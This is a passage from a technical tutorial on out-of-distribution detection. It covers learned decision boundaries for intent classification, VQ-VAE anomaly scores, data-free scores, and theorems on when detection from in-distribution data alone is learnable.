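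The tutorial also covers simpler and faster monitors. One replaces the decision diagram with a table of patterns that a graphics processor can search in parallel. Another stores only the lowest and highest value that each neuron reached in training, plus a small margin, and warns when a new value falls outside this range. Without the margin, it could raise many false alarms. With 1,000 training examples and 40 neurons, up to 8% of new familiar inputs could fall outside at least one neuron's range, even if they behaved exactly like the training examples. A variant therefore warns only when more than a fixed number of neurons are outside their ranges, and that number is another setting to choose.

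### A learned radius for each kind of request

*Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) draws a ball around each known kind of request to a dialogue system. BERT, a pre-trained language model, turns each request into a list of numbers. The centre $c_k$ of class $k$ is the average of its training examples, and the method learns the radius $\Delta_k$ during training. The system flags any request outside every ball. The validation set contains only known classes, so the method needs neither OOD examples nor the held-out threshold that Khosla and Gangadharaiah used.

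The radius is meant to be large enough to cover most known requests but small enough to exclude unknown ones. The loss penalises examples outside the ball for being too far out and examples inside it for being too far in. The two cases combine into a single absolute value:

$$\mathcal{L}_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\,\lVert z_i - c_{y_i}\rVert - \Delta_{y_i}\Big|$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of numbers for training example $i$ and $y_i$ is its class. The radius that minimises the average absolute difference is the median of the examples' distances from the centre. If five examples lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best radius is 3. So at its exact minimum, the loss leaves half of each class outside its own ball.

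The built-in cut-off is therefore an ID-quantile threshold for each class, with the quantile fixed at 50%. To use 95% instead, an operator could multiply the penalty for examples outside the ball by 0.95 and the penalty for those inside by 0.05.

In practice, the balls must have accepted more than half of new familiar requests. If a detector rejects half of a class, the F1 for that class can't exceed 0.67, but on a dataset of banking questions the average F1 for known classes was between 0.71 and 0.86. This may be because BERT normally adds random noise during training, which would push the training examples further from the centre than new ones.

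The banking dataset has 77 kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues treated a quarter, half or three-quarters of them as known and left the rest for the test set, so the OOD share fell as the number of known kinds rose. The table gives the F1 with OOD as the positive class. The last column gives the same score for an imaginary detector that always catches 80% of OOD inputs and flags 28% of ID inputs.

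| Known classes | Approximate OOD share | Softmax cut-off of 50% | Learned radii | Imaginary fixed detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The learned radii beat the softmax baseline by a wide margin, but nobody had adjusted the baseline's 50% cut-off to the data. A fairer comparison would have used a softmax threshold that flagged the same fraction of known requests as the radii did. The changing mix alone could explain the whole drop in the radii's F1 from 0.85 to 0.66, as the imaginary detector shows.

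### Later boundaries for text

Small changes to the rule can change the answer. For example, a request might lie 2 units from the centre of "lost card", whose radius is 1, and 3 units from the centre of "exchange rate", whose radius is 4.

- The original rule accepts the request because it is inside one of the balls, then labels it "lost card" because that centre is nearest.
- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, check only the ball with the nearest centre, so they flag it.
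- *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (2024) allows several balls per class and picks the nearest centre among the balls that contain the request, so it answers "exchange rate".

In *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) object that the original radius depends only on examples of its own class, so it would not shrink even if many unknown requests fell inside the ball. Their method therefore shrinks each ball when examples from other known classes come too close and expands it when those examples are far away. The operator has to choose what counts as close and far, and how strongly these examples affect the radius.

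A ball also extends equally far in every direction, although the examples of a class may vary much more in some directions than in others. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, replace it with an ellipsoid, which accepts an example $z$ if

$$\lVert A_k(z-c_k)\rVert \leq \Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the average distance of the class's training examples from the centre, and training adjusts the matrix $A_k$. In two dimensions, a matrix that doubles the second coordinate would halve the boundary's width in that direction.

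In Zou and colleagues' method, known examples outside the ellipsoid push it outwards, while artificial OOD examples push it inwards. The artificial examples are blends of known examples from different classes, usually with one class dominating. Zou and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two datasets of user requests and one of technical questions.

Zou and colleagues' method has settings for the number of classes in each blend, the proportions and the strength of the inward push, although they describe learned boundaries as a way to avoid tuning thresholds by hand. A stronger push makes the ellipsoids smaller and the detector stricter. The artificial OOD examples are all blends of familiar requests, which real unfamiliar requests may not resemble.

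### Discrete codes that still need a threshold

Discrete codes don't automatically provide a cut-off. Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2020), in *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders*, look for anomalies in medical scans using a network that compresses an image into a grid of codes and then reconstructs it. Each code is the number of an entry in a learned dictionary. For brain scans, the dictionary has 128 entries and the grid is 20 by 20, so each slice gets 400 codes.

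The network always picks the nearest dictionary entry, so it can't produce an unassigned code. A second network therefore learns which codes tend to occur together in normal scans and estimates the probability $p_i$ of each code given the ones before it. The score adds up the improbable codes:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,-\log p_i > \lambda} -\log p_i$$

With $\lambda = 7$, only codes with a probability below about 0.09% count toward the score. If three codes have probabilities of 20%, 1% and 0.05%, the score is 7.6, which comes entirely from the third.

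The operator has to choose a second threshold, for the total score, because flagging every image with a score above zero would flag far too many. Naval Marimont and Tarroni report that 7 is the 98th percentile in their validation set. If this holds for the brain scans, an average slice has eight codes above 7.

They chose $\lambda$ using scans from four people for each part of the body. The organisers of a competition had added artificial anomalies to these scans. Their method's AUROC was 97% for brain slices and 83% for abdominal slices, compared with 90% and 65% for a standard method. These figures may be too optimistic because they come from the same scans used for tuning. But the method also came second at detecting abnormal scans on the competition's hidden test set.

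### A score that needs no data

Someone who downloads a trained classifier may not have its training data, so they may be unable to set even an ID-quantile threshold. Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, compute OOD scores from the network alone.

Some of these scores rely on the fact that training makes a network confident about familiar inputs. One measures the angle between an input's features and the weights of the predicted class. Others draw on the means and standard deviations that many networks store during training so they can rescale their internal values. An input whose values differ greatly from these statistics is probably unfamiliar.

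No single score worked everywhere. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, one of the scores based on stored means had an AUROC of 100% for random noise but only 34% for Tiny ImageNet photographs. Begon and Geurts therefore add up most of their scores $h_i$:

$$H(x) = \sum_i \frac{h_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each score come from random noise images, which anyone can generate. On the same network, the sum had an AUROC of 97.8% for house numbers, compared with 91.9% for the softmax score, and 88.9% for Tiny ImageNet, compared with 87.1%.

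The sum still has no usable cut-off. Zero is the average score of random noise by construction, but as a threshold it would miss most Tiny ImageNet images on another CIFAR-10 network, where more than three-quarters of them scored below −79. A threshold of −123 would catch over 75% of these images and flag a quarter of the CIFAR-10 ones, but nobody could have found that number without data.

Begon and Geurts recommend setting the threshold after deployment. This is straightforward with a few labelled inputs. Without labels, they suggest either looking for two well-separated groups of scores or guessing the OOD share and flagging that fraction of inputs. But if an operator guesses 10% and the true share is 1%, at least nine out of ten flags will be false alarms, even if the score ranks every input perfectly.

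## What must a detector assume if it has never seen an unfamiliar example?

ID data can show how often a detector raises false alarms, but not how many OOD inputs it misses. Any detector built from ID data alone therefore relies on an assumption about OOD inputs. For example, suppose each input is a single number and ID inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the hit rates of three rules that each flag 5% of ID inputs.

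| Rule | OOD inputs around 2 | OOD inputs around −2 | OOD inputs packed around 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Flag below −1.96 or above 1.96 | 52% | 52% | 0.01% |
| Flag between −0.063 and 0.063 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 10% |

(The packed inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the others have 1.)

In-distribution data alone gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. Unless a rule flags every input, the OOD inputs could all fall in the region it accepts, and it would then catch none of them.

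Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that even perfect knowledge of the ID distribution doesn't guarantee detection. For any score that gives many different inputs the same value, as a single number computed from an image does, some OOD distribution has exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID distribution, so the AUROC is 50%. In their example, ID inputs form a round cloud of points in a plane, and the score depends only on the distance from the centre. If the OOD inputs keep the same distances but all lie on one diagonal line, the score can't separate them from the cloud, although the difference is easy to see in a plot. *GradPCA* (2025) proves a similar theorem and uses it to argue for defining OOD inputs as those that the ID distribution could never produce.

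A better model of the ID data can make a worse detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ID inputs around 0 and OOD inputs around 2. The detector flags inputs that are improbable under a model of the ID data. Under the correct model, very low and very high inputs are equally improbable, and the detector's AUROC is 86%. If the model's mean is wrongly placed far below 0, only high inputs count as improbable, and the AUROC rises to 92%. The wrong model does better because the OOD inputs happen to be high.

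### Two definitions of learnable

These counterexamples let the OOD inputs lie anywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask how far one has to narrow the possibilities before learning can succeed. They start from a list of possible situations, each with an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and an OOD share. An algorithm receives $n$ labelled ID examples and has to do well in every situation on the list. There are two versions of "well":

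- **Under risk**, the algorithm outputs a finished rule. If we ignore confusion between known classes, its risk is its overall error rate, $(1-\pi)P + \pi(1-T)$. Detection is learnable if the expected gap between this risk and that of the best available rule is at most $\epsilon(n)$, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows and is the same for every situation.
- **Under AUC**, the algorithm outputs only a ranking of inputs, and the gap is the shortfall in AUROC from the best available ranking.

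### What an unknown OOD share does to each

Suppose an operator somehow knows that ID inputs follow the bell curve around 0 and OOD inputs the one around 2, but not π. The threshold with the lowest error rate is 1.00 at π = 1/2, 1.80 at π = 1/6 and 3.30 at π = 1/100. The training data contains only ID inputs, so it looks the same in all three cases, and the operator can't use it to choose a threshold, however much there is. At π = 1/100, a threshold of 1.00 misclassifies 16% of inputs, compared with just under 1% for the best threshold.

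Detection is therefore not learnable under risk here. Fang and colleagues turn the argument into a condition that must hold whenever π can take any value:

$$\inf_h R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the risk at share π, $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are the risks on ID inputs alone and OOD inputs alone, and $\inf_h$ means the lowest value that the available rules can approach. For the bell curves, the right side is zero, because flagging nothing avoids all false alarms and flagging everything avoids all misses. The left side is 16% at π = 1/2, because no single rule avoids both. The same conflict arises whenever ID and OOD inputs overlap and the available rules can avoid either kind of error separately. If the list contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable under risk unless all the available rules flag the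 same inputs.

Not knowing the OOD share doesn't matter when detection is measured by AUC. Fang and colleagues prove that if detection is learnable under AUC for some list of situations, it stays learnable when the list also includes those situations at every other OOD share. In the example, ranking inputs from low to high is best at every π. But the ranking doesn't set a threshold, so an operator who has it still wouldn't know whether to flag inputs above 1.00 or above 3.30.

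Learning under AUC can also fail because the possible OOD distributions are too varied. Suppose OOD inputs either all lie around 2 or all lie around −2. The best ranking for each case has an AUROC of 92%. An algorithm trained only on ID data can't tell the cases apart, so to succeed it would need one ranking that reached 92% in both. That ranking would also reach 92% on an even mixture of the two, but no ranking gets above 86% on the mixture.

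### Why it isn't enough for ID and OOD inputs to be separate

Overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar distributions causes much of the trouble, so one option is to assume there is none. For example, a distribution that produces photographs of animals and vehicles presumably never produces a house number. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but untestable.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that it isn't enough to assume that ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, possibly with one tiny gap, and OOD inputs all sit at a single point inside the gap. A finite sample will almost surely not reveal so small a gap. Let $q$ be the probability that the trained detector accepts a given point it hasn't seen. The error rate is at least $\pi q$ if the OOD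 inputs sit at that point, and $(1-\pi)(1-q)$ if there is no gap. The larger of the two is lowest at $q = 1-\pi$, where both equal $\pi(1-\pi)$. So for every algorithm, some situation without overlap has an expected error rate of at least $\pi(1-\pi)$. At π = 1/6, that is 14%, compared with 17% for flagging nothing.

Fang and colleagues also prove a positive result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For fully connected networks, including those that apply a threshold to a softmax or energy score, detection is learnable with a large enough network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10. The theorem guarantees low error only with enough examples, which could be far more than any realistic dataset contains.

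### The no-free-lunch theorem

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learning. In uniform learning, the operator can specify in advance a sample size that is enough for every situation on the list. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm determines when it has enough examples. It always stops eventually, but nobody can say in advance how many it will need.

Their no-free-lunch theorem rules out uniform learning if the list of situations meets two conditions:

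1. If the list contains a pair of ID and OOD distributions, it also contains every other pair that occupies the same two regions.
2. For any number $m$, however large, there are $m$ inputs that the situations on the list divide into ID and OOD in every possible way.

The proof takes $3N$ such inputs and randomly makes $2N$ of them ID and the other $N$ OOD. After $N$ training examples, at least $N$ of the ID inputs are still unseen, and the detector cannot tell them apart from the OOD inputs. If it flags all unseen inputs, it raises false alarms on at least half of the ID data. If it accepts them all, it misses every OOD input. No algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below the smaller of $\pi$ and $(1-\pi)/2$. When at most a third of inputs are OOD, this bound equals $\pi$, the error rate of a detector that never flags anything.

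### A minimum distance makes detection possible

Detection becomes easier if every OOD input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every ID input. The detector can then accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the ID region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this method learns non-uniformly. It learns uniformly if the ID region also has a diameter below a known limit $R$. Without that limit, the no-free-lunch theorem applies again.

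The proof divides the space into $M$ small cubes, where $M$ is below $(2\sqrt{d}\,R/\tau)^d$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions, and requires enough examples to hit every cube that matters. With $R = 10$ and $\tau = 1$, one dimension needs at most 20 cubes, and about 3,000 examples give a 99% chance of a false-alarm rate below 5%. Ten dimensions could need $10^{18}$ cubes, and networks in this field often have hundreds or thousands of features. Real data probably fills far less of the space than the proof allows for. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that detectors work in practice because real data has favourable properties like this, and because benchmarks don't use the worst possible OOD inputs.

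The distance $\tau$ is itself a threshold on the distance to the nearest training example. The theorem assumes $\tau$ is known, but a practitioner would have to estimate it from data. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible without a minimum distance if familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap and either density changes gradually, but the operator must then know in advance how gradually. Fang and colleagues consider it an open question when detection is feasible for OOD inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

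### When a known OOD share offers no advantage

Garov and Chaudhuri also compare the case where the OOD share is known with the case where it could be anything from 0 to 1. They prove that if the problem is realisable, detection is learnable in both cases or in neither, and this holds for uniform and non-uniform learning. A problem is realisable if the available rules can get arbitrarily close to zero error in every situation on the list, which is impossible if ID and OOD inputs overlap.

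If the overall error rate is low enough at one share of OOD inputs, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate must both be low. For example, if the error rate is 0.5% at π = 1/6, the miss rate can't exceed 3% and the false-alarm rate can't exceed 0.6%, so the overall error rate is at most 3% at any other share. The requirement is stricter when OOD inputs are rare. At π = 1/100, the overall error rate would have to be 0.03% or lower to guarantee a miss rate of at most 3%.

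This doesn't justify a threshold tuned for F1 on overlapping scores, because the overlap makes the problem unrealisable. It also doesn't guarantee good precision. With a miss rate of 3% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, more than a third of flags would be wrong at π = 1/100.

### What quantile thresholds and exact matching assume

The theorems don't favour any particular detector, but they do suggest asking what each one takes for granted.

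| Rule | Assumption about ID inputs | Assumption about OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ID-quantile threshold | New ones score like the calibration examples | They score above the threshold |
| Exact match | The network usually outputs the code of a known class | They land on unassigned codes |
| Distance to training examples | The training examples leave few gaps wider than $\tau$ | They lie more than $\tau$ from every ID input |

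An operator can check the middle column with ID data. The rules differ in the last column, and an input can satisfy one assumption while violating another. In the toy codebook, the fox had a maximum logit of 6, half the clear dog's, but still got the code for dog, 1110. A toy dog on wheels with the outputs (6, 5, 4, 1) would have a maximum logit of 14, higher than the real dog's, but its code, 1111, is unassigned. A threshold that flags maximum logits below 8 would flag the fox and accept the toy dog, while exact matching would do the reverse.

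Both rules fail if the network computes the same features for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of planes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance between features could detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, because the network's training never required it to tell cats from dogs. They didn't test binary codes, but bits computed from such features would probably overlap too, giving many dogs the code for cat. Training without labels doesn't avoid the problem. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail if a network keeps only the information its training task requires and the task is independent of the labels that define the ID classes.

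### Evidence for and against each assumption

The evidence that OOD inputs score high is mixed. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models with logit-based scores, including the maximum logit and energy. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, the detectors missed more than 60% of OOD images on average. Some ID images also scored high. ImageNet photographs that show several kinds of object are familiar but hard to label, and the scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

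There is less evidence for exact matching. Counting unassigned codes can't replace that evidence, because clothing images have matched digit codes.

To test either assumption for a particular application, an operator can collect unfamiliar inputs that the system might receive, keep them out of all tuning, and count how many the finished detector accepts. A clinic would learn more from scans made on another hospital's machine than from photographs of house numbers. If the detector accepts none of 300 inputs, its miss rate for that kind of input is probably below 1%. If it accepts 100 of them, the assumption is wrong for that kind, even if the detector does well on others.

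When a detector fails this test, a further experiment can help locate the fault. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same sources. If even this classifier can't separate them, the problem is probably in the features, and a new threshold won't help much. (Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which goes too far, since a non-linear classifier might do better.) If the classifier can separate them, the features contain the information and the detector isn't using it. One possible fix is to select the most useful directions among the features. This improved one distance-based detector by more than 10 points of AUROC on average, but directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

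None of these tests covers kinds of input that nobody thought to collect. Unlabelled deployment data can't solve this by itself. Balachandran points out that any method without labels needs some assumption to tell new OOD inputs from a change in the familiar ones. Labelling a random sample of accepted inputs provides direct evidence of what the detector misses. Suppose a detector flags 600 of 10,000 inputs, 60 of them correctly, and a reviewer finds five OOD inputs among 1,000 of the accepted ones. That suggests about 47 misses among all 9,400 accepted inputs, which would mean the detector catches about 56% of OOD inputs. Because this estimate rests on only five observed misses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 80%.
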